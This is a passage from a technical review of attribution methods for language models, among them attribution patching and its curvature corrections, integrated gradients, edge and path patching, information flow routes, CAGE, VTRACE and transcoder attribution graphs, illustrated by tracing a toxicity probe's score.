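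Σⱼ (new aᵢⱼ − old aᵢⱼ) · ∂M/∂aᵢⱼ

In the example with match scores of 8 and 0, this uses the true drop of 0.88 in the attention weight. If M changes by 10 for each unit of that weight, the estimate becomes −8.8 rather than −0.03. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

To handle cancellation, AtP\* uses a step called GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time. In the example of the head and the MLP block, blocking the gradient through the MLP block's layer leaves an estimate of −10 for the head, so the head is less likely to be missed. GradDrop then averages the absolute values of all these estimates. It requires as many backward passes as the model has layers, or about half that if the passes share intermediate results. Because taking absolute values discards the sign, GradDrop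 can identify components for closer inspection in a concept trace but can't show whether they raised or lowered S.

Kramár and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. For attention components, most of the improvement came from recomputing the softmax. GradDrop recovered a few neurons whose effects the plain estimate had badly understated, but it helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation tended to be specific to one prompt.

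They also recommend actually patching the components with the largest estimated effects. This exposes overestimates with little compute, but it misses components whose estimates are wrongly near zero. To check for those, they patch random subsets of the remaining components and calculate, at a chosen level of confidence, how large an effect could have been missed.

### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, start from the next term of the expansion:

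Δ = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the activation. The curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function did not predict the error. The curvature of the whole path to the output was 2 to 66 times as large, and its correlation with the neuron's own curvature was 0.04. Correcting with the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%.

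The full table H would have more than 5 million entries for one activation in Gemma-2-2B, but the correction can be computed without writing it out. The dot product of the gradient with δ is a single number, and differentiating it again gives the vector Hδ, called a Hessian-vector product. The correction is half the dot product of Hδ with δ.

The ratio of the correction to the original estimate serves as a reliability score:

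R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |∇M · δ|

For a² moving from 1 to 3, R is 4/4 = 1, so the neglected term is as large as the estimate. A real example is an attention head in the fifth layer of GPT-2 that detects repeated names in the IOI task. Its measured effect was 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads, but attribution patching estimated it at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th. Its reliability score was 1.32, and the correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

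In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large. Zhang and Wang suggest using the score to decide which components to correct. But computing R already requires the correction, so this saves no computation for a single correction step. The score is more useful for deciding where to use a method that takes more compute, such as a real patch.

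A large step can leave a large remainder. For M(a) = a³ and a move from 1 to 3, the true change is 26. The first-order estimate is 6 and the correction adds 12, which leaves a remainder of 8. Splitting the move at 2, and computing a new gradient and correction there, gives estimates of 6 and 18 for the two halves, which reduces the remainder to 2. With K sub-steps, the remainder shrinks roughly as 1/K².

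Zhang and Wang measured errors on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The metric was the log-probability of the correct next token. The tasks were IOI, fact completion and "greater-than", in which the model must complete a date range with a later year.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, 10 steps | GIM |
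|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 | 54.71 |
| GPT-2, greater-than | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 | 41.35 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 | 34.07 |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 16.53 | 9.07 | 6.58 | 6.63 | 25.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 | 77.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | not run | 30.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | not run | 71.35 |

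In Pythia-410M, a single correction step more than doubled the error on IOI. This can happen when the response flattens out. For example, if M(a) = 1 − e⁻ᵃ and a moves from 0 to 3, the true change is 0.95 and the first-order estimate is 3. The correction subtracts 4.5, giving −1.5, which is further from the truth and has the wrong sign. Smaller steps avoid the overshoot, and five of them brought Pythia's error below that of plain attribution patching.

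GIM, a method by Edin and colleagues, changes how gradients pass through the softmax to undo a known underestimate. It did significantly worse than attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks, but it is designed to find faithful sets of connections rather than to estimate the effects of single heads. In a smaller comparison on Pythia-410M, however, GIM reduced the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. Zhang and Wang's own implementation of AtP\* reached 2.9%, and one correction step reached 1.0%.

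The large errors on facts probably have another cause besides curvature. If integrated gradients moves only one head's activation, its estimate should approach the measured effect as the number of steps grows. But on IOI in Pythia-410M, increasing the steps from 10 to 35 raised its error from 17.26% to 18.47%. The five-step correction levelled off at almost the same error, and the two methods also agree closely on facts in Gemma. Since both methods should converge on the measured effect but instead settle on the same wrong value, they may be estimating something slightly different from what was measured.

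### What the correction costs

Zhang and Wang measure compute in backward passes per head. Attribution patching needs one, a K-step correction needs 2K, and integrated gradients needs one per step. They say their correction takes 3.5 times less compute than integrated gradients, but that compares five correction steps (10 passes, 18.03% error) with 35 steps of integrated gradients. With 10 steps, and so the same number of passes as the correction, integrated gradients had a slightly lower error. Across nine tasks at 10 passes per head, the two methods tied on seven and the correction did better on two.

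They also say that integrated gradients is infeasible for models of 8 billion parameters, where it would take about 25 GPU-days per task. By their count, the five-step correction needs just as many passes, yet they ran it on Llama-3.1-8B. They say this was possible because one Hessian-vector product can cover all components at once. This takes little compute, but it also includes interactions between components. For example, let M = a₁a₂ and let both activations move from 1 to 2. Swapping either one alone changes M by exactly 1, which attribution patching estimates correctly. A joint product would add a correction of ½ to each estimate, making both wrong.

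*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), which shares two authors with the earlier paper, reports less favourable timings for corrections computed one component at a time. For IOI in Gemma-2-9B, correcting 256 neurons in a layer took 18.7 seconds with one step and 169 seconds with five, while patching all 14,336 neurons in the layer took 125 seconds. In another test, one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 real patches.

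### Learning from a few real patches

Their alternative, Guided-AP, patches some of the neurons and uses the errors in their estimates to adjust the other estimates. On a single prompt, the errors for many neurons in a layer tend to have the same sign. Guided-AP patches 64 neurons, chosen to cover the range from small estimates to large ones, and takes the median error. It then patches the 192 neurons with the largest remaining estimates and adds the median error to the estimate for every neuron it has not patched.

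For instance, if the 64 patches show that the estimates for most neurons are about 0.01 too low, the method raises all the unchecked estimates by 0.01. The sample has to be representative. An adjustment based on the median error of the 256 neurons with the largest estimates made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

In Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time on patching the largest estimates. The error was already small with plain attribution patching. In a comparison of 30 IOI prompt groups, the total error was 1.47% of the total effect for plain attribution patching, 1.29% after patching the largest estimates and 0.95% with Guided-AP. Which method is faster depends on the accuracy one needs. Guided-AP took 2.1 seconds per layer to get the error below 1% on the full set of IOI prompts, while patching the largest estimates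 took 16.4. On a subject–verb agreement task, patching the largest estimates reached that accuracy sooner, in 0.4 seconds against 1.3.

Zhang and colleagues also tried correcting each head's average effect on a task using errors measured on a different set of prompts. On facts, this reduced the error by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models. On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the error by 52%, probably because the method had mainly measured heads with large estimates, whose errors were not typical. The single-prompt version is the relevant one for explaining why a particular text raised a concept score, and it needs no data from other texts.

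### Relevance coefficients in place of the gradient

Relevance patching takes a different approach and changes the slope itself. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the formula for attribution patching but use the modified gradient from relevance propagation:

Δ̂ = ∇̃M(a) · δ

RelP still takes two forward passes and one backward pass. With S as the metric, ∇̃S is nearly the effective target that LTP computes at each layer, so anyone who has run LTP can get a similar estimate by taking the dot product of the effective target with δ instead of with the activation. The two vectors differ because RelP's experiments used the ordinary gradient in attention, so RelP doesn't correct for saturated attention weights.

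For M = a², treated as a product of a with itself, the rule for products replaces the slope 2a with a. When a moves from 3 to 0, this gives an estimate of −9, which is the exact change, while the ordinary gradient gives −18. When a moves from 1 to 3, the rule gives 2, which is further from the true change of 8 than the gradient's 4. The relevance rules suit swaps towards zero, and whether they help with other swaps needs to be tested experimentally.

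Rezaei Jafari and colleagues ran that experiment on 100 pairs of IOI prompts, using the difference between the two names' logits as the metric. The table gives the correlation with real activation patching, first for attribution patching and then for RelP.

| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
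| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.391 → 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.230 → 0.549 |

The most striking gain is for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, where attribution patching had almost no correlation with the measured effects. A few blocks may account for much of this gain, because a single block with a large effect and a bad estimate can sharply lower the correlation over all blocks. In GPT-2 Small, for example, the ordinary gradient is unstable at the first MLP block, which acts almost like a second embedding table.

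In newer models with gates, the gains for MLP outputs are smaller, and in Qwen2-7B neither method's estimates are close to the measured effects. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that even in GPT-2 Small, attribution patching was slightly better for attention outputs. A high correlation doesn't guarantee that the estimates are the right size, since halving every estimate would leave the correlation unchanged.

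### A failure outside language

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared real and estimated patches in two robot-control models that take camera images and a written instruction and produce a movement. They altered the instruction, for instance by replacing a word with a synonym, reversing a direction such as "left" or deleting the whole text. They then copied activations from the run with the correct instruction into the altered run. The metric was the squared difference between the predicted movement and the one in a demonstration.

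The estimates had a correlation of 0.946 with the measured effects in the model GR00T N1.7, but only 0.089 in π0.5. The clearest errors were for reversed directions. In four layers of π0.5, the estimates for these were slightly positive, at most 0.0013, while the measured effects were strongly negative. Leaving out the reversed directions raised the correlation only to 0.097, so other changes must also have contributed to the low correlation.

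Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that the response to reversed directions may cross a threshold or level off, which the gradient can't capture. The metric alone can't explain the failure, because the same metric worked with the other model. The two models differ in how instructions enter the part that plans movements, but also in other ways, so the experiment does not isolate the cause. Anyone using attribution patching on a new model should first compare some estimates with real patches.

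### Using a concept score as the metric

Most of these tests measured how well the estimates work for token predictions, using a logit difference or the log-probability of one word. A concept score could be easier to estimate. It is linear in the activation that the probe reads, so the estimate is exact for anything the last block adds at the probe's position. It also doesn't pass through an output softmax, which would add nonlinearity.

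A small test on Pythia-410M supports the point about the softmax. For 128 neurons in the last layer, Zhang and Wang found an error of 40.9% when the metric was the log-probability and 33.3% when it was the raw logit, which has the same form as a concept score.

On the other hand, as with LTP, the linear approximation could be less accurate for a probe's direction than for a logit. Its accuracy also depends on the pair of prompts. The first-order estimate is least reliable for large changes, and replacing "idiot" with "artist" may change the activation at that word a lot.

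The gradient estimate for a concept score can be checked without extra runs. Swapping in the entire residual stream from the "artist" run at one layer, at every position up to the probe, makes the rest of the computation match that run. The true effect of the swap is therefore the difference between the two scores, already known from the forward passes. The estimated effect is the sum of ∇S · δ over those positions. Suppose the original note scores 102 and the "artist" note scores 90, so the true effect is −12. If the estimates at layer 5 add up to −5, they leave out more than half of the effect of the swap at that layer.

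Repeating the sum at each layer shows where the approximation starts to fail, because it must become exact as the layers approach the probe. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, since errors at different positions can cancel and swapping the whole stream is different from swapping one head. The components with the largest estimates still need real patches. For a text as short as the moderator's note, patching the top 50 takes 50 partial forward passes.

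## Methods that follow a path

"Path" has two meanings in this field. In integrated gradients, a path is a line in activation space along which the input changes gradually from a baseline to the actual text. Following this line helps with the curvature that makes a single gradient misleading. In path patching and information flow routes, a path is a route through the network, for instance from "idiot" through an attention head and an MLP block to the probe. Following this route shows which components carried the information.

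### Integrating along a line

Let x be the embeddings of the moderator's note and x′ those of the baseline. Integrated gradients gives the token at position i the score

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∇ᵢS(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

where ∇ᵢS is the gradient of the concept score with respect to the embedding at position i. As α goes from 0 to 1, all the embeddings move together from the baseline to the note.

To see what the scores add up to, let g(α) be the concept score at point α on the line. By the chain rule, its slope is

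g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∇ᵢS

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

S(x) − S(x′) = Σᵢ IGᵢ

If the note scores 102 and the baseline 90, the token scores add up to exactly 12. The method needs no special rules for softmaxes, gates or normalisation, and it loses no relevance between the concept and the input.

The total is the same for any smooth path between the two endpoints, but each input's share depends on the path. Suppose S = ab, and a goes from 0 to 2 while b goes from 0 to 3. On the straight line, a and b each get 3 of the total 6. If a rises first, b is zero while a changes, so a gets nothing and b gets all 6.

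The baseline matters at least as much. Relevance propagation gave half the credit for an unusual product to a factor b, even though b equals 2 in nearly every text. Integrated gradients can avoid this if the line starts at a typical text, where b is already 2 and a is 0. Only a changes along that line, rising to 5, so a gets all the credit for the product of 10.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) uses the embedding of the end-of-sequence token as the baseline, and *GRAINS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) uses zeros or a mask token. A matched sentence such as the "artist" note is more natural than these, but, as before, the words it shares with the original get zero attribution.

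All-zero embeddings are an awkward starting point for models that normalise before each block. Halving every embedding leaves RMSNorm's output almost unchanged, so the first block adds its usual output to a stream of half the usual size. The points on the line are therefore not weaker versions of the text. Much of the change in S may also happen very close to zero, in a region that a sum with few steps does not sample.

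Any baseline creates some version of this problem. The point halfway between "idiot" and "artist" is not the embedding of any word, and nothing in training ensures that the model behaves sensibly there. Yet the gradient there counts as much as the gradient at the real text.

In practice, one replaces the integral with an average over m points, each of which takes a forward and a backward pass. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", which introduced integrated gradients, recommends 20 to 300 steps. Walker and Ewetz use 20, and Nguyen and colleagues use 5 for text. Cheng and colleagues take the gradient in the middle of each step rather than at its end, which makes the error shrink as 1/m² instead of 1/m without extra computation. For S = 10α² and five steps, the endpoints give 12 and the midpoints give the correct value, 10. The scores should sum to S(x) − S(x′), so anyone can check whether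 m was large enough.

Nguyen and colleagues have some evidence that the signs of the scores are meaningful. Their target was the difference in log-probability between a preferred and a dispreferred answer. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, deleting the tokens with the most negative scores strengthened the preference for the better answer, and deleting those with the most positive scores weakened it. They then masked the top tokens, recorded how the activation at the last token changed, and built steering vectors from these changes. The dot product of such a change with v is how much masking those tokens changes a concept score read at the last token.

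### Scoring connections along the line

The same averaging can improve attribution patching. The residual stream is a sum, so each component's output reaches every later component as a separate term, and one can treat each connection as an edge in a graph. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) counts more than 79,000 in Gemma-2-2B, with each head's queries, keys, values and output as separate nodes.

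Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, introduced edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). With S as the metric, it gives the edge from component u to component v the score

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥS(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))

where zᵤ is u's output on the actual text, z′ᵤ its output on the matched text, and ∇ᵥS the gradient with respect to v's input. The score estimates how S would change if v received u's output from the matched text instead. Like plain edge attribution patching (EAP), it needs a matched prompt whose tokens line up with the original's, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out.

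Hanna and colleagues tested the scores on six word-prediction tasks in GPT-2 small. They kept only the n highest-scoring edges, gave all the others their values from the matched text, and measured how much of the model's behaviour remained. On subject–verb agreement, the edges chosen by EAP preserved none of the behaviour until n reached 1,000, mainly because EAP, unlike EAP-IG, scored the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP block too low. On naming the country of a capital, EAP-IG preserved at least 0.2 more of the behaviour than EAP at every n. On indirect object identification, both methods levelled off at about 0.6, while edges chosen by real patching quickly passed 0.8.

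Surprisingly, EAP-IG's estimates of effect size had only a slightly smaller average error than EAP's, and its ranking of all edges agreed less well with real patching. It did better on roughly the top 50 edges, which matter most. Three steps were enough, and averaging the gradients at the two real texts worked about as well on every task except subject–verb agreement. If the metric is a² and a moves from 1 to 3, that average gives (2 + 6)/2 × 2 = 8, the exact change. Averaging the two gradients also avoids blended inputs, which makes it a sensible first choice for a concept score.

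One can blend activations instead of embeddings, but this requires separate runs for each layer. In the benchmark *MIB* (2025), blending embeddings scored at least as well as blending activations in 10 of 11 combinations of model and task. Another variant, *EAP-GP* (2025), aims to reduce the saturation that makes gradients vanish.

EAP-IG has a flaw of its own, because a component's activation need not change at a steady rate while the embeddings do. Suppose two components each contribute a² to the score and each go from 0 to 1, so that patching either one changes the score by 1. If one rises as α² and the other as √α, EAP-IG gives them 0.67 and 1.33. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, fix this by multiplying each gradient by the activation's change during that step:

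Σₖ ∇S(at step k) · (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

With small steps, both components get a score of 1. This score is called conductance. Its sum over all positions of the residual stream at any one layer equals S(x) − S(x′), by the same chain-rule argument as before. EAP-IG's scores inside the network are not guaranteed to sum to this difference.

### How stable the edges are

Researchers usually average edge scores over many prompts and keep the top edges as the model's circuit for a task. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeated this on 100 random resamples of each dataset, for three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, and the circuits changed considerably. Part of the reason is that edges matter more on some inputs than on others. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the effects varied widely between inputs even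 when Méloux and colleagues computed them exactly. EAP and its successors added further noise.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the circuits they found. Conductance gave circuits that overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's. But no scoring rule could remove the effect of wording. When they found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement sentences in GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups by sentence template, and the two groups shared almost no edges. Sun found a similar effect for addition in Gemma-2-2B, where the ranking of edges depended on which of the two numbers had more digits.

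This is a bigger problem for someone who wants one circuit for toxicity than for someone who wants to explain the moderator's note, because a trace of one text doesn't average over prompts. But that trace may not apply to another note that reports the same insult in different words.

Faithfulness scores for single texts can be extreme when S(x) and S(x′) are close. The score is usually the share of the difference S(x) − S(x′) that the selected edges reproduce. If the note scores 102 and the matched note 101, an error of 2 points in the reproduced score is 200% of the difference. Wu, Tonin and Cevher attribute most of the extreme values they saw to small denominators like this one, so it is better to also report a concept trace's error in points of S.

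### Patching one route

An ordinary activation patch spreads through every later component. Path patching confines it to one route. Let h be the output of a head in layer 8 at "platform" in the moderator's note, and h′ its output in the "artist" version. To test the route from this head through the MLP block in layer 15 to the probe, one gives h′ to that MLP block and leaves every other component with h. The block's new output then goes only to the probe. If x is now the residual stream that the block reads at "platform", the effect is

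Δ = v · [MLP(x + h′ − h) − MLP(x)]

Every other head and block keeps its output from the original note, even if the change would normally have reached it.

Path patching separates effects that an ordinary patch combines. In the earlier example, a head added 10 to S directly and made a later MLP block subtract 9, so patching the head changed S by only −1. Path patching gives −10 for the direct route and +9 for the route through the block.

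Following paths is difficult because there are so many routes. Information can pass through each block or skip it on the residual stream, so each block doubles the number of routes. With 44 blocks below a probe at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, there are 2⁴⁴ routes, or about 18 trillion, at a single position. Counting the eight heads in each layer separately gives 18²², or about 4 × 10²⁷, even ignoring which earlier positions each head reads from. By contrast, the number of edges grows only with the square of the number of components.

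A backward pass handles this by adding up all routes as it goes, as the effective target does. It gives the total for each component but doesn't show which routes contributed to it. To see individual routes, one has to discard most of them. Hanna and colleagues choose which to keep with a greedy search that starts at the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge leading into a component already selected. For a concept, the search would start at the probe.

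### Keeping only the strong edges

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, also work down from the top, but without gradients or a matched prompt. They start at the final activation of one position, which is a sum of the vectors that flowed into it, and score how close each vector z is to the sum y:

proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖z − y‖₁, 0)

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. An edge's importance is its proximity divided by the total proximity of all incoming edges. The algorithm keeps the edges whose importance exceeds a threshold τ, moves to the activations they came from, and repeats the step until it reaches the embeddings. It freezes the attention weights throughout.

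Ferrando and Voita say the method is about 100 times faster than patching. It took 5 seconds on 50 indirect-object prompts, compared with a published time of 8 minutes for ACDC, the automated search based on real patching. The ratio is 96, but the two times were measured separately, possibly on different hardware. The comparison also leaves out attribution patching, which needs only three passes. Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) repeat the claim in *LM Transparency Tool* and provide an interactive version in which the user can adjust τ. They tested it on models with up to 30 billion parameters.

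The routes included most of the heads that earlier patching studies had found, plus several that were active on almost every prompt. Those generic heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for contrast prompts. *The Same But Different* (2024), which uses both path patching and information flow routes, likewise reports that the routes tend to include more generic components and form larger circuits than path patching does.

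Not needing a contrast prompt is an advantage because a patching result can depend on the details of the contrast. For the task of completing "from the year 1741 to the year 17", the original patching study used a contrast prompt with a start year ending in "01". Ferrando and Voita found that nearly the same heads were important for that prompt as for the 1741 prompt, which makes sense because the model still has to find a larger number. With a start year ending in "00", the heads responsible for the comparison became less important.

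The main weakness for tracing a concept is that the importance scores don't depend on the concept. Suppose two components write z₁ = (5, 0) and z₂ = (1, 2), so y = (6, 2). Their importances are 0.625 and 0.375. If the concept direction is v = (0, 1), the concept score is 2 and comes entirely from z₂, the component with the lower importance. Components whose outputs point against the sum often get zero importance, so the method can also miss components that lowered the concept score. One could keep the algorithm but replace proximity with the dot product of each vector with the effective target.

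The threshold could still discard evidence that arrives in small pieces. Suppose ten edges, each with an importance of 0.02, carry content from the quotation, and one edge with an importance of 0.1 carries content from "report". With τ = 0.03, which Ferrando and Voita used in some experiments, the trace keeps "report" and loses the quotation, although the quotation supplied twice as much in total. Because the search works downward, it also never reaches anything below a discarded edge. A simple precaution is to lower τ and check whether the top tokens change.

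### Through the model's own words

Suppose the model now writes several sentences of reasoning about the note before giving a decision, and the toxicity probe fires near the end. The strongest direct cause may be a word the model wrote, such as "insult". Stopping at that word would leave the activation untraced to the evidence in the prompt. The prompt can influence the late activation directly, through attention, and indirectly, by affecting which words the model writes. A backward pass over the finished text treats the written words as fixed inputs, so it misses the indirect influence.

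Walker and Ewetz's method, Context Attribution via Graph Explanations (CAGE), links the steps in a graph. It applies an ordinary attribution method to each generated token, with all earlier tokens as inputs. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest to sum to one, which gives one row of a matrix A. The total influence over all routes is then

A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

The series ends because no token can influence an earlier one.

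For example, let the word "insult" owe 0.8 to "idiot" and 0.2 to "report", and let the late concept score owe 0.1 to "idiot", 0.3 to "report" and 0.6 to "insult". Counting only direct influence, "report" comes first. Following the graph, "idiot" gets 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58 and "report" gets 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42. (In CAGE every row explains a generated word. Using a concept score for the last row would be a small extension.)

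Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five base methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They attributed whole sentences rather than tokens. In one test they added irrelevant sentences to arithmetic problems and measured how many of the relevant sentences received roughly their fair share of the attribution. CAGE beat direct attribution in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. They also deleted sentences in order of attribution and measured the probability of the original output. CAGE did better in all 40 comparisons on the arithmetic problems, by 16% on average.

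CAGE's gains depended heavily on the base method. On arithmetic in Llama 3 8B, where a lower deletion score is better, it improved the score for integrated gradients only from 0.429 to 0.412. For a base method that replaces each sentence with end-of-sequence tokens, it improved the score from 0.285 to 0.221. That base method has an advantage here because the test deletes sentences in the same way.

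A drawback of CAGE's scaling is that a predictable word such as "of" has as much influence to pass back as a word that depended closely on the prompt. Dropping negative scores also hides anything that lowered the concept score. But Walker and Ewetz found that keeping negative scores made the results substantially worse, and they argue that signed values become unstable as they pass through the graph. *DeltaTrace* (2026), a more recent method, produces signed attributions for reasoning models.

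FlashTrace, by Pan and colleagues, avoids building the whole graph. It attributes a span of output, measures how much of the attribution falls on generated tokens, and traces that part further back for a limited number of steps. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that stopping early loses evidence spread over many weak routes. In one of their examples, a vision-language model answers a question about a photograph in which an officer's cap is the key evidence. Direct attribution ranks the cap 164th of 176 image patches, following the strongest route ranks it 51st, and adding up all routes ranks it 2nd.

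Their method, VTRACE, first measures how much each token's attention content contributes to the updates at later tokens. It keeps only positive contributions, and it subtracts the average content of image tokens or text tokens so that what all of them share doesn't count. With W as the scaled matrix of these contributions, it adds up all routes as

γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + … = (I − γW)⁻¹ − I

where γ sets the weight of longer routes. Finally it masks the image, the text, and both, and uses the changes in the response's probability to put image and text scores on a common scale.

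Yuan and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen3-VL-8B by restoring or deleting the top-ranked image and text tokens first. Higher is better for restoring and lower for deleting. These are the results on two of their six benchmarks:

| Method | MMStar, restoring / deleting | MathVista, restoring / deleting |
|---|---|---|
| Information flow routes | 0.507 / 0.222 | 0.516 / 0.269 |
| AttnLRP | 0.529 / 0.219 | 0.512 / 0.274 |
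| FlashTrace | 0.554 / 0.204 | 0.574 / 0.241 |
| VTRACE | 0.581 / 0.180 | 0.647 / 0.178 |

Most of VTRACE's advantage seems to come from adding up the routes. Without that step, its average restoring score fell from 0.610 to 0.470. Explaining every generated token took 0.26 seconds, barely more than the 0.24 seconds for one span, because both use the same matrix. At about 3,000 tokens, VTRACE used 31 GB of memory, compared with 87 GB for AttnLRP.

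VTRACE's matrix leaves out the MLP blocks and, like information flow routes, does not depend on a concept direction. The test also kept the model's response fixed and measured how probable it remained as the input changed. If the reasoning already contains the word "insult", deleting "idiot" from the prompt may hardly lower a toxicity score read near the end. To measure the full effect, one has to delete the word, let the model write its reasoning again, and compare the average score over several runs.

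## Tracing a probe through sparse features

A heatmap over the moderator's note might attribute most of the toxicity score to "idiot", but it wouldn't show what the model detected in the word. The model may have detected only a rude word, or it may have detected an insult aimed at a person and taken account of the quotation marks around it. The heatmap would look much the same in both cases, although only a probe that relies on the second could distinguish a reported insult from a real one. Path methods give intermediate steps, but a step such as "the fifth head in layer 8" is hard to interpret because a single head or MLP block does many unrelated things.

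Sparse features can serve as named steps in a trace. If researchers have found that one feature responds to insults about intelligence and another to reported speech, they can trace a path from "idiot" through these features to the probe. An attribution graph diagrams such a trace for one text, with features as nodes and their contributions to one another as edges.

### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder names what is in the residual stream at one layer, but a trace still has to cross the MLP blocks between layers, where gates combine many features at once. A transcoder avoids this by standing in for the block. It reads the block's input x and predicts the block's output as a sum of a few feature directions:

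MLP(x) ≈ b + Σₖ hₖ dₖ, with hₖ = ReLU(eₖ · x + cₖ)

This is the autoencoder's formula with the block's output on the left instead of x. Each feature reads from the stream along eₖ and writes to it along dₖ. Suppose feature s writes at some position and feature t reads there in a later layer. Ignoring normalisation, s then contributes

hₛ (dₛ · eₜ)

to t through the residual stream. *Circuit Insights* (2025) points out that this separates what depends on the text, hₛ, from a connection strength that is the same for every text.

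*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads at one layer but can write to the output of every MLP block from that layer up. Ordinary transcoders tend to represent the same concept again in each layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they produced a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoders collapsed into features in layer 1. In graphs for a capital-city analogy, the average path from a token to the output had 3.7 steps with ordinary transcoders and 2.3 with cross-layer ones.

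The shorter graph may also be less accurate. With ordinary transcoders, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other through the layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this interaction, so it misdescribes the original model if the model works that way.

### Building the graph

Transcoders only approximate the MLP blocks they replace. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP blocks of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder of 10 million features. The resulting model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts, though the test excluded the easiest cases. To explain the model's behaviour on a particular text, the researchers therefore run the original model and add an error term for whatever the transcoder missed in each block's output. They also freeze the attention weights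 and the normalisation divisors. Every activation then matches the original run exactly, and the connections between features are linear.

The graph has a node for each active feature at each position, each token's embedding, each error term and the target. An edge adds up all the direct routes between two nodes, along the residual stream and through the frozen heads. For a route through one head, from feature s at position j to feature t at position i, the contribution is

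hₛ aᵢⱼ (M dₛ) · eₜ

Suppose a feature for insults has an activation of 4 at "idiot", a head at "platform" attends to "idiot" with weight 0.6, and (M dₛ) · eₜ is 0.5. This route contributes 4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.2 to feature t. Feature t's value before the ReLU is the sum of the edges into it plus constant biases.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a way to compute the edges between nodes without listing the routes. The method takes the dot product of the residual stream with the direction that the target node reads, then runs one backward pass with the nonlinear parts frozen. The edge from an earlier node is the gradient at that node multiplied by the node's output. One pass gives all the edges into one node, and the method repeats this for every node in the graph, whereas relevance propagation needs a single pass for the whole trace.

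If the target is a logit, the direction is the token's column of the output matrix minus the average column. For a concept score, the direction is instead v at the probe's layer and position, and the rest of the procedure can stay the same.

Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to one. They then compute each node's influence over all paths with the series A + A² + A³ + …, where A is the matrix of scaled edges, and discard the weakest nodes and edges. CAGE uses the same series. With the default settings, pruning removes about nine tenths of the nodes, and the graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour.

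Absolute values make this influence harder to interpret. If a feature receives 10 from one node and −9 from another, both nodes count as important, although together they add only 1. One has to check the signed edges to find out whether a feature raised or lowered the concept score.

### Where the trace breaks off

An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a backward trace that reaches one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues measure how much of the influence on the output can be traced back to the input tokens. In one pair of example graphs, the share was 61% with the cross-layer transcoder and 37% with ordinary transcoders. The ordinary transcoders accounted for nearly as much of the input to each important node (78%, compared with 80%), but their paths were longer, so a trace was more likely to reach an error node.

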